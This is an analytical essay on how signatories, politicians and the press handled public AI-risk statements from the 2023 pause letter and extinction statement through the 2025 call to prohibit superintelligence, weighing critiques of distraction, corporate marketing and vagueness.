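Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec of MIT noticed that press coverage of the open letter calling for a six-month AI pause discussed Musk and Tegmark at length but almost none of the other signatories. For *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), they emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Hardly any of the participants had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter describe.

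Moshe Vardi, the computer scientist who had passed Kissinger's essay to a colleague in 2018, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. An anonymous signatory signed without reading the whole text because they wanted somebody to pay attention. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. The roboticist Alan Winfield hoped to reach regulators because he expected them, rather than a thousand signatures, to make a difference. These people's concerns included misinformation, unhealthy attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and the concentration of power, as well as the alignment problem.

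Struckman and Kupiec wrote their paper for a university course, nobody peer-reviewed it, and about three-quarters of the people they contacted did not contribute. Signatories with reservations may have been especially keen to explain themselves, so the proportions could be quite different among those who did not contribute. But even a handful of cases like Vardi's make a signature doubtful evidence of what someone believes. Some computer scientists signed the pause letter without sharing its alarm, which the mild letter of January 2015 had not expressed. A journalist who counted names would have overestimated how many experts expected a disaster, and a critic who accused the signatories of ignoring present harms would have been unfair to many of them.

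### Twenty-two words

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* leaves out almost everything that Vardi could have objected to. It declares that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority alongside other ...". The statement is a single 22-word sentence and does not mention a pause, a regulator or a research budget.

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that the statement was short because he wanted to unite experts who shared a general concern but disagreed about the specific risks and remedies. He said that a menu of 30 interventions "dilutes the message" (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). He also thought that people would object to small details in a longer text (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*).

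He also wanted to create common knowledge. A professor who privately fears extinction may say nothing because she thinks she is nearly alone, and the colleague in the next office may do the same. If both see hundreds of respected names on a public list, each learns that others are worried and that everybody else now knows it too, so speaking up is less risky. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. This works best on people in AI research, the audience whose respect the field had found hardest to win.

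The organisers first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google so that he could speak freely. It then spread to the AI companies, where employees added their names. More than 350 people had signed when the center published it. The signers included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz, who had chaired the sceptical panel of 2009. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. They had shared the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, did not sign, and neither did any of Meta's leaders.

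People from outside AI played a smaller part in the statement than they had in 2014. Bill Gates, the environmentalist Bill McKibben, the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, the US congressman Ted Lieu and Taiwan's digital minister, Audrey Tang, all signed it. A former head of state, Kersti Kaljulaid of Estonia, appears in the last line of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), beneath a long list of computer scientists. The center evidently thought that the experts' names would promote the statement best.

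However, the sentence doesn't specify how AI might cause extinction. One signatory might fear a misaligned superintelligence, while another might fear terrorists who use an obedient AI system to design a virus. These dangers call for different work, and only the first concerns the alignment problem. The signatories also called the risk a priority without estimating how probable extinction is. A government can reasonably prioritize a 1% danger if the loss would be total. The center blurred the distinction between priority and probability in the headline of its press release, which put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War".

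### Leaders take up the claim

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, responded within two weeks, telling journalists on 12 June that the alarm bells over generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, were "loudest from the developers who designed it". He said these experts had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war, and added, "We must take those warnings seriously" (Guterres, 2023, *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*). But he soon added that generative AI "must not distract us" from the damage digital technology was already doing, and he spent most of his remaining remarks on hate and lies online, the subject of the briefing.

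*UN chief warns AI threat on par with 'nuclear war'* (Massoud, 2023) presented the comparison between AI and nuclear war as Guterres's own. The claim had grown at each step. The signatories had put extinction from AI next to nuclear war on a list of priorities, the press release turned this into a comparison of scale, Guterres spoke of an equal threat, and a newspaper attributed the comparison to the United Nations.

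Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in full on 13 September, in her annual State of the Union speech to the European Parliament. She attributed it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" (ANSA, 2023) and called for an international panel on AI like the one that summarises climate science for governments. She also urged the Parliament to adopt the AI Act, the EU's planned law on AI, "as soon as possible" (von der Leyen, 2023). She praised the voluntary rules that seven large technology companies had accepted in the United States and announced that European start-ups would be able to train their models on the EU's supercomputers. Few people who took the danger of extinction literally would have gone on to offer AI developers more computing power, though she could reply that small firms were not building the dangerous systems.

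Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, said the most about the claim and was the most careful with it. He spoke at the Royal Society in London on 26 October, a week before his government hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, first discussed weapons, terrorism, fraud and cyberattacks. He then said that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely, mentioned superintelligence, and quoted the extinction statement. He added that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now" and that some experts thought it would never happen.

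He also said he was acting because so many of the biggest developers of AI warn of such risks, and that "leaders have a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act". Here a head of government gave an endorsement as his reason and announced a policy in the same speech. Such evidence is missing for Hawking and weak for Kissinger. But the endorsement he cited came from developers, and he did not mention Gates or any other famous outsider, so his speech supports the value of expert signatures more than the value of celebrity.

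The press again attributed the experts' words to the politician. The headline of The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) ended with "Sunak warns". In the conservative magazine the Spectator, Heale wrote in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (2023) that "Dr Doom" would at times have been a fitting nickname for him. As with the mockery of Kissinger, the joke was about the speaker rather than the researchers.

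King Charles recorded a video for the summit's opening session on 1 November. Elston (2023) reported that he spoke of "significant risks" and wanted the technology to remain "safe and secure", which is far milder than a warning of extinction. He also expected AI to help cure diseases. According to LBC's *King warns of urgent need to ‘combat significant risks of powerful AI’*, he said that "many of the greatest thinkers of our age" considered the rise of AI as important as the discovery of electricity or the harnessing of fire. Soteriou's *King Charles warns AI risks need to be addressed*, which LBC published later, attributed the comparison to the King alone. Because a British monarch stays out of party politics, he could give the summit dignity and draw viewers, but he could not propose a policy.

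In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable AI models. They did not mention extinction, but they did refer to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is close to a definition of the alignment problem and more informative than anything in the extinction statement. Somebody with technical knowledge had clearly helped draft it. The governments also named bias, privacy and disinformation, promised to support research on the safety of the most advanced systems, and agreed to meet again in 2024, but they accepted no limits on what anyone could build.

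The company heads would probably have had their meetings without the statement. Roose reported that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had met President Biden and Vice President Harris earlier in May, before the center published it, and millions of people were by then using chatbots. The statement did give politicians a short text signed by respected people, which they could quote without having to defend an argument of their own.

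### The institute Britain founded

Sunak announced in his speech an AI Safety Institute, which he called the world's first. He said that only the companies developing AI were then testing its safety, and that the government should not "rely on them marking their own homework". The institute would examine new models for everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. He refused to rush legislation, arguing that nobody can write sensible laws for something they don't yet understand. Without legislation, the institute depended on the goodwill of the companies, which had given Britain privileged access to their models and could presumably withdraw it.

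Sunak said Britain had already put £100 million into a taskforce on AI safety, more than any other country. That sum was more than fifty times what the field's two main organisations had spent in 2014. In the same speech, he mentioned almost £1 billion for a supercomputer and another £100 million for using AI against diseases. He wanted Britain to lead in building AI as well as testing it, and argued that a country known for safe AI would attract more of the new jobs and investment.

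In February 2025, under a Labour government, the technology secretary Peter Kyle changed the AI Safety Institute's name to the AI Security Institute. It continued to study the gravest dangers, such as AI helping people develop chemical and biological weapons, and took on more work on crime. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Unlike most political responses to a celebrity's warning, the institute has lasted beyond its founding prime minister's time in office. But its new name reflects the lesson of Washington after 2018, that governments find it easier to spend money on security than on safety.

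### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The distraction objection became prominent in the weeks after the statement. In a June 2023 editorial, the journal Nature argued that talk of AI destroying humanity hinders effective regulation of the harms AI is causing now. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, called it a "ghost story" that hijacks attention. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said it diverts money and lawmakers' time. Soon after hosting Sunak's speech, the Royal Society (2023) wrote that hype could distract people from privacy, bias, misinformation and the effects of AI on work.

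Most of these critics asserted the effect without explaining it, but four researchers writing in the magazine Noema explained that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it. If a parliamentary committee has ten days for hearings on AI and gives six to extinction, it has only four left for other witnesses, such as a woman who lost her benefits because of a faulty program. But the talk of extinction might also lead the committee to take five more days from its inquiry into broadband, leaving more time for both subjects. Limited attention is compatible with either result, so the objection needs evidence.

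Some evidence from American policy goes against the objection that warnings of extinction draw attention away from present harms. Five months after the statement, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. Buolamwini herself described it as "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of both parties in Congress introduced bills on subjects such as deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections. The Bletchley summit fits the objection better, because three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with matters related to existential risk and only one with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers replied that other international bodies and national laws were already dealing with those harms.

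Funding for work on AI's current harms also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $0.57 million over five years. That month Ford also gave $1.1 million over two years to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru runs, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. On 1 November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms, but set no timetable. Foundations take months to decide on grants, so some of these decisions may have been well advanced before the statement appeared.

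One analyst tested for the effect more directly, using Google searches since January 2022 to compare interest in existential risk with interest in present harms and the people who campaign against them, after allowing for interest in AI generally. For most topics, the effect could not be distinguished from zero. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their usual variation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for copyright fell by 0.3. A rise of that size would move a topic from its median week to about the 62nd percentile. The analyst was closer to the AI safety field than to its critics and acknowledged that hidden causes could have produced these figures.

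Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich avoided that problem by running experiments, published in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online studies with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their considerable worry about immediate harms, which concerned them much more.

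This is the best available evidence on public opinion, and it contradicts the idea that people who hear about extinction stop caring about discrimination. It is weaker evidence about governments, because ministers have to decide what goes into a bill, while survey respondents can worry about everything at once. The British institute is a better example for the critics, since Sunak included bias in its work and his successors gave it less emphasis. But the ministers spoke of security, so concern about extinction may not have been the reason for the change.

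Many defenders of the statement never accepted that people had to choose between addressing present harms and addressing extinction risk. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its press release that it was crucial to address harms people already feel. After the summit, Britain's four national academies, including the Royal Society, asked for action on both immediate effects and existential risk in the Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). McKibben signed even though he had more to lose from a distraction than most signatories did. When Meyer asked him why he had signed something that might draw attention away from climate change, he answered that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and still hoped it might address one of these challenges in time.

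### Does it serve the AI companies?

Other critics asked who benefits from the statement, and on the day it appeared the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether it was a marketing ploy. These critics argue that the warning makes the product look good, because only a very powerful technology could be so dangerous. They are answering the view that executives who say their product might end civilisation should be more believable because they appear to be speaking against their own interest.

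The fullest version of the charge comes from AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by demanding more research. He argues that AI executives found a different way to avoid regulation, which was to draw attention to enormous future dangers. This made discrimination and deepfakes look small and implied that only the makers of AI could control it. He notes that some executives called for a pause in March 2023 but that none of them paused. He doubts that they planned this at a secret meeting and thinks it more likely that they noticed the story helped them and promoted it.

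Some of his history is wrong. He writes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published the extinction statement, but the Center for AI Safety published it and they signed it. He mentions von der Leyen's praise for voluntary rules but not her call, in the same speech, to adopt the AI Act quickly. He also says that official documents had previously ignored such dangers, and gives American ones from 2016 as an example, but the White House considered superintelligence that year before setting it aside.

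The charge doesn't depend on these details. Its best support is that few people at the leading companies signed the pause letter, which would have stopped their work, while their chief executives' names appeared near the top of the extinction statement, which required nothing of them. Meyer made this point immediately, writing that the lack of detail appealed to people like Altman because it made the technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do. Peta Masters, a researcher quoted in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), worried that leading developers had an interest in mystifying non-specialists.

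The AI companies did not invent the argument that AI could cause human extinction, which researchers at two small organisations were making in 2014, before OpenAI existed. Hinton gave up his job at Google to speak about it, and professors such as Russell and Bengio signed the 2023 statement without having an AI company to promote. Corporate interests also gave some executives reason to play down extinction. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, warned in November 2023 against letting speculative predictions crowd out nearer problems, and Aidan Gomez, who ran the AI company Cohere, called long debates about extinction an absurd use of time. If extinction talk were plainly good for business, these two should have joined in. Altman had told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should regulate advanced AI and license its developers. Licences could have burdened OpenAI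 or protected it from smaller rivals, depending on how lawmakers wrote them.

The suspicion still did some damage. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, which defends speaking bluntly about extinction, discusses an AI safety bill that failed. Some of the bill's supporters thought a weaker version might have passed. The piece instead quotes J.D. Vance's objection that regulation would "entrench the tech incumbents", and concludes that politicians had mistaken a bill about extinction for an attempt by large companies to capture their regulator. Vance could have held that view without hearing of the statement. But company heads who sign a warning make the view easier to hold, and academics who sign with them also lose credibility with people who distrust the companies. Sunak's speech shows the opposite effect. He trusted the companies and found the warning convincing precisely because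 the developers had made it, so their signatures raised the field's credibility with him.

A person's motive for making a claim can't establish whether it is true. Tobacco companies had an interest in disputing that cigarettes caused cancer, and scientists refuted them with evidence about cancer. Someone who thinks Altman exaggerates for profit still has to evaluate Hinton's warnings.

### The fear of crying wolf

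Some people in the field were uneasy about their success, and in June 2023 one researcher warned colleagues that they might have achieved too much too soon. Many experts thought that AI capable of causing extinction was more than ten years away. If those experts were right, the researcher argued, the public would hear about extinction in 2023, see no sign of it for years, and by 2028 remember the whole affair as "a bit silly". Politicians who had spoken up would feel embarrassed. The danger might then become acute just as leaders grew reluctant to listen, and the people who had concentrated on bias and misinformation would seem to have been right.

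The researcher thought the field should prepare for this, but did not consider the outreach a mistake. The field should say openly that nobody knows when the danger will arrive, avoid gloating, and cooperate with researchers who studied present harms, since they also wanted outside audits and legal liability for AI companies. Colleagues reasonably objected that AI would probably keep improving visibly, so the concerns of 2023 would not seem foolish in 2033. Others answered that visible progress could have the opposite effect. If millions of people used AI every day and found it pleasant and useful, they might conclude that the pessimists had tried to hold back something harmless.

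So far the evidence supports the objection more than the warning. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, warned online that AI could kill everyone, and his post drew more than 100 million views within days. Fortune (2026) compared this with Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million views, and with a warning from another departing Anthropic researcher, Mrinank Sharma, which drew about a million in February 2026. It concluded that the argument had hardly changed but that the public was more open to it than ever. Famous people also remained willing to speak out, and in 2025 royals, broadcasters and clergy signed a call to prohibit superintelligence.

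View counts are a crude measure because they include people who came to laugh. They have also not risen steadily since 2023, as Sharma's post drew far fewer views than Coxon's did only seven months later. Coxon and Leike were insiders, so the response to their posts is little guide to how a prime minister's credibility would survive a failed prediction. Sunak protected himself against that in 2023 by calling the loss of control unlikely and giving no date. The extinction statement gives no date either, so events could not easily embarrass its signatories. Hinton took a greater risk by speaking of five to twenty years, though even the early end of that range does not arrive until 2028.

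## Royals, broadcasters and clergy in the 2025 superintelligence statement

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to ban the development of superintelligence. The signatories it advertised included Prince Harry, two conservative American broadcasters and an adviser to the Pope. The call went much further than the 2023 extinction statement, in which experts and company heads called the danger a priority without asking for any particular action. Many of the famous people who signed in 2025 had never worked on AI.

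### Thirty words and a poll

The Future of Life Institute's 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions hold. Scientists must broadly agree that it will be built safely and kept under control, and the public must strongly support building it. To meet the first condition, researchers would have to solve the alignment problem and convince most of their colleagues that they had. The second would let the public refuse a superintelligence even if every scientist thought it safe. Neither Hawking, who had asked for research, nor Kissinger, who had asked for a commission of eminent thinkers, had suggested giving the public a veto.

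More than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities had signed the statement at its launch, according to Diario Extra's *Piden poner fin al desarrollo de la superinteligencia artificial*. The Future of Life Institute announced more than 15,000 signatures the same day. An undated copy of the statement's website shows 71,390, of which 5,000 came from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The institute's list of its open letters, which dates from March 2026 or later, gives 134,015. Anyone could sign online, so the growth since the launch is evidence of public interest but little evidence of expert opinion.

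The institute released a poll of American adults with the statement and reported the results in its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which its website now dates to the following March. In the poll, 73% of respondents wanted robust regulation, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the unregulated status quo. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* explained that the 64% combines the 30% who thought people should never develop superhuman AI with the 34% who would accept it once someone had confirmed that it was safe.

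Max Tegmark, the institute's president, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He apparently subtracted the 5% from 100%, which counts everyone without a clear opinion as an opponent. In 2016, Oren Etzioni had overstated the results of his survey of AI researchers in the opposite direction. Tegmark didn't need to exaggerate, since 64% is a large majority for a demand that most Americans had probably never heard.

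### Recruiting from both sides

A public figure's endorsement can put off as many people as it persuades. If only Democrats had called for a ban, many Republicans would have had a reason to oppose it before reading it, so the institute looked for supporters on both sides. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* reported that the organisers included Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck among the supporters to try to appeal to Trump's movement. Trump's own staff were trying to reduce limits on AI at the time.

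Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed, as did Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama. The religious signatories included Walter Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals; Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader whom Transformer described as one of Trump's earliest supporters; and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. The signatories were varied enough that someone who disliked half of them would probably still trust at least one.

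Hardin introduced Prince Harry and his wife Meghan as "digital safety advocates", a role that only modestly qualifies them to judge superintelligence. Their main value was presumably publicity, since newspapers worldwide write about whatever they do. Tegmark welcomed the wider range of supporters. He told reporters that until then "it's mostly been the nerds versus the nerds", and that criticism of the race to superintelligence had now become mainstream.

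Tegmark also wrote to the chief executives of all the major American AI developers, though he didn't expect them to sign. He said he sympathised with them because they felt irresistible pressure to keep up with one another. His remedy was to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the US government stepped in. This explains why he wanted such a mixed list, because engineers will find it harder to feel proud of their jobs if their priests, unions and favourite radio hosts all object than if only a few rival academics do.

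The strategy brought no immediate access to the White House. Transformer noted that Michael Kratsios, director of its science office, had recently dismissed existential risk, and that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had accused the AI company Anthropic of "fear-mongering" a week before the launch. But the statement did reach conservatives outside the government. Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, reported the two conditions in full and respectfully introduced Bengio and Hinton as "godfathers" of modern AI to readers who might have expected an attack on American industry.

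### The reasons they gave

Struckman and Kupiec had to email the signatories of the 2023 pause letter to learn why they had signed. In 2025 the institute published notes from about a dozen signatories with the press release, so anyone could see that they had different dangers in mind.

Stuart Russell argued that the statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and would only require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers say has a significant chance of killing everyone. Moore shared the field's concern about machines "that nobody knows how to control", but added that building them would be immoral. The actor Stephen Fry feared a power that people could neither understand nor control. Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official, thought developers must not release such a system until they know it can't escape human control.

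Other signatories had different worries. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, wrote that the pursuit of superintelligence threatened the foundations of "our common humanity", and she asked for AI that serves dignity and justice. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt was less of an outsider than he looked, because his wife, Tasha McCauley, had served on OpenAI's board. He asked whether AI needed to "groom our kids, turn us all into slop junkies" and make fortunes from advertising, which he said was what technology companies meant by superintelligence. But chatbots that flirt with teenagers already exist and are nowhere near superintelligence, so the ban he signed would not affect them.

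Prince Harry wrote that AI "should serve humanity, not replace it", and that the true test of progress would be "how wisely we steer". "Replace" could mean lost jobs, lost friendships or extinction. The institute's preamble to the statement is equally broad, listing concerns that range from "human economic obsolescence" through freedom, dignity and national security to "potential human extinction".

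The two conditions suit these two kinds of signatory. Russell's worry would largely disappear if scientists had good reason to agree that a superintelligence was controllable. Robinson's would remain, because even a perfectly obedient machine could leave most people with nothing useful to do, but the condition about public support would let her keep objecting. The signatories could therefore support the same policy while worrying about different problems. The weakness is that a government can satisfy some of them without addressing the others' concerns. A law against flirtatious chatbots, for example, would please Gordon-Levitt without addressing the risk of extinction.

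### What Pope Leo XIV has said

Benanti signed for himself, and an adviser's signature doesn't commit the Pope or the Vatican to anything. But several news outlets stressed his role. Transformer put "Pope's AI advisor" in its headline, and Diario Extra called him the Vatican's leading expert on AI. A hurried reader could easily conclude from this coverage that the Catholic Church wanted to ban superintelligence.

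Two days after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution with an encyclical on the condition of workers. He said that AI was part of another industrial revolution and posed new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour. In a message to a conference on AI in Rome that June, he raised its possible effects on children's intellectual and neurological development.

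The two speeches are closer to Robinson's reasons than to Russell's, and neither was about machines escaping human control. Both came months before the statement, so they don't show whether he would support a prohibition. *Protect what's human* (Combs, 2026) reports that he has also given an audience to Megan Garcia, an American mother who sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI after her son killed himself following long conversations with a chatbot. Her campaign concerns a harm that AI may already be doing to children.

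The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) uses Leo's words to make a different argument. It takes its title from his call for an "unarmed and disarming peace" and warns of an AI race as dangerous as the nuclear one. That comparison is the declaration's, not the Pope's. Quoting the comparison as papal teaching would repeat the mistake newspapers made in 2023, when they attributed the experts' comparison with nuclear war to António Guterres.

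### The headlines and the scientists

The celebrities got most of the attention in headlines. Castanet, a Canadian news site, mentioned only Prince Harry and Meghan in its headline, and Transformer chose Meghan, Bannon and the papal adviser. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) paired the prince with a Nobel laureate who helped invent the technology. Of these four, only The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* gave the scientists the whole headline, and it focused on their fear of extinction.

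The scientists still featured more prominently than in 2014, when the Independent named Hawking's three co-authors only in the notes at the end. Castanet identified Hinton and Bengio as pioneers, mentioned their prizes and quoted Russell at length. Diario Extra named Prince Harry in its first sentence but began its list of signatories with Hinton, Russell and Bengio. By 2025 the researchers were well known themselves, so editors no longer had to choose between a famous name and an expert one, and the statement could gain attention without losing credibility, at least among people who read past the headline.

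The mix of signatories also attracted coverage in its own right. The headline of Harrison Dupré's *Steves Unite* seems to be a joke about Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, and in the article she marvels at a "staggeringly idiosyncratic array" of religious, media and technology figures. Some readers will have remembered that Bannon and Prince Harry signed the same statement but forgotten what it said. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* presented the same variety as a sign of success and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

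### Hype and vagueness

AI companies exaggerate what their products can do, and a warning about superintelligence might help them do it. Castanet gave the recent example of an OpenAI researcher who claimed that ChatGPT had figured out unsolved mathematical problems. Mathematicians ridiculed the company because ChatGPT had only found solutions that were already online. Tegmark agreed that plenty of AI was "overhyped" and that investors should be careful, but replied that AI had advanced much faster over the previous four years than most people had predicted.

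That answers someone who thinks AI has stopped improving, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is near. Tegmark gave AFP a better reply, which Diario Extra printed. He said it makes no difference whether superintelligence is two years away or fifteen, because building it without rules is unacceptable either way. If it turns out to be a fantasy, a ban on it would deprive nobody of anything. The institute weakened this defence by saying in its press release that leading experts believe superintelligence is less than ten years away, since many of them do not.

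The suspicion that such warnings are marketing is also weaker than it was in 2023, because the 2025 statement asks the government to prohibit the technology. Sam Altman and his fellow executives could sign the 2023 extinction statement without changing their plans. Musk's example shows why the public might doubt businessmen who sign. He was the most prominent signatory of the 2023 pause letter, and according to Castanet he was quietly founding his own AI company at the time.

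The charge of vagueness is more serious. The institute did not specify who would enforce the prohibition, how many dissenting scientists would prevent a consensus, or which country's public would have to approve. It also defined superintelligence in two ways. Superintelligence must outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks in the preamble, but only on most of them in the press release. A system that surpassed everyone at mathematics, programming and law but could not write a good joke or manage a team might be allowed under the first definition and prohibited under the second.

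*New Statement Calls for Not Building Superintelligence*, an essay by a supporter, discusses the view that any reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect AI development. Its author reads the statement more strictly, as saying that under anything like present conditions, nobody should be allowed to take an action that has a substantial chance of being the immediate cause of superintelligence. The author adds that a statement meant to create common knowledge doesn't have to propose a particular policy. Dan Hendrycks had defended the brevity of the 2023 statement in much the same way.

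This is a fair defence of a petition, but it only postpones the difficulty. Suppose a company wants to train a model ten times larger than its last one. If one signatory puts the chance that the new model will be superintelligent at 1% and another puts it at 30%, they will disagree about whether the ban applies, and the statement includes no way to settle the disagreement.

### Asking for praise for a blunter book

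That same year, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI sought famous allies another way, by asking well-known people to praise their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, before publication. The book makes its claim in the title, and endorsers had to react to its whole argument. Their praise therefore answers one of Holden Karnofsky's old complaints, that he couldn't tell whether prominent backers of MIRI agreed with MIRI's beliefs.

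In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares described who responded when he and Yudkowsky sought comments on their book. Their unsolicited emails to celebrities such as Obama and Oprah Winfrey got few replies. They had more luck with people they had a very distant connection to, including the economist Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and Stephen Fry, who later signed the October statement. Of about seven national security professionals, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said there was no time to read the book. Most people who worked in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private but would not do so in public.

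Soares concluded that people are ready to hear about the danger "if you speak bluntly and with courage". He argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker's manner, so someone who seems embarrassed to mention extinction teaches them that the idea is embarrassing. He described urging the other guests at a dinner to tell an elected official what they really thought. The boldest of them suggested that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years, was a greater worry.

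Soares also gave examples of what to avoid. One was saying that AI companies endanger civilisation in "unlikely but extreme cases" when the speaker considers the danger substantial. Rishi Sunak had used almost these words in 2023. Sunak may have believed them, in which case Soares would object to his estimate but not to his honesty.

The endorsements are weaker evidence than Soares thought. He acknowledged that they were filtered "in some ways", since people who disliked the book mostly kept quiet. Seven security professionals are too few to represent their profession. The endorsements also show that the endorsers were receptive, but not that blunt language made them so, because nobody sent a milder book to a comparison group. The silence of people who work in AI is the most worrying for the field, since they are best able to judge the technical argument, though some may have feared for their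 jobs.

A friend of Soares who had helped draft an unsuccessful Californian AI bill provided slightly better evidence. The friend had argued for caution but admitted that the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their idea of what people in Washington would accept. The friend also pointed out that bluntness might work in 2025 even if it would have failed in 2023.

Others in the field objected to parts of the advice when they commented on the essay. One feared that talk of extinction would make people suspicious, because they have learned to distrust anyone who demands attention for a tiny chance of an enormous loss. Soares answered that this was a reason to speak plainly, because people who privately think the danger is large do harm when they argue from tiny chances instead. Another commenter was annoyed by people who treat a contentious belief as obvious, since this suggests they haven't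 understood the listener. Soares agreed that nobody should pretend, and said he wanted people to state their real view without shame. A third rejected the book's title as false but agreed with Soares on this. In its most defensible version, the advice is that someone who puts the risk at 5% should say so as calmly as Yudkowsky gives his far higher estimate.

Blunt warnings may do more serious harm. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, Chris Lehane of OpenAI and other industry insiders blamed the incendiary rhetoric of "doomers". An account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about the book. A post doesn't establish a motive, and the essay on courage recommends being polite as well as frank. But the accusation still damages the field's reputation among people who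 have read neither the book nor the posts.

### Buying an audience on YouTube

ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, got far more views from paid collaborations and sponsorship than from its own YouTube channel. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the channel's videos received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a popular creator received 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million.

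The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects of this kind and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley also supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of their output was about AI's impact on society. For a decade, wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading universities, think tanks and governments to take existential risk seriously. But the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk last among their possible concerns about AI, below lost jobs and damage to relationships.

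ControlAI sponsored an episode of *SciShow*, but the programme's star, Hank Green, did not fully share the campaign's view. He told the newspaper that he took several views of AI seriously but leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", so a viewer who heard the episode as his own warning would have been mistaken. Green was entitled to sell the campaign access to his audience without endorsing its message, as long as the audience knew he was doing so.

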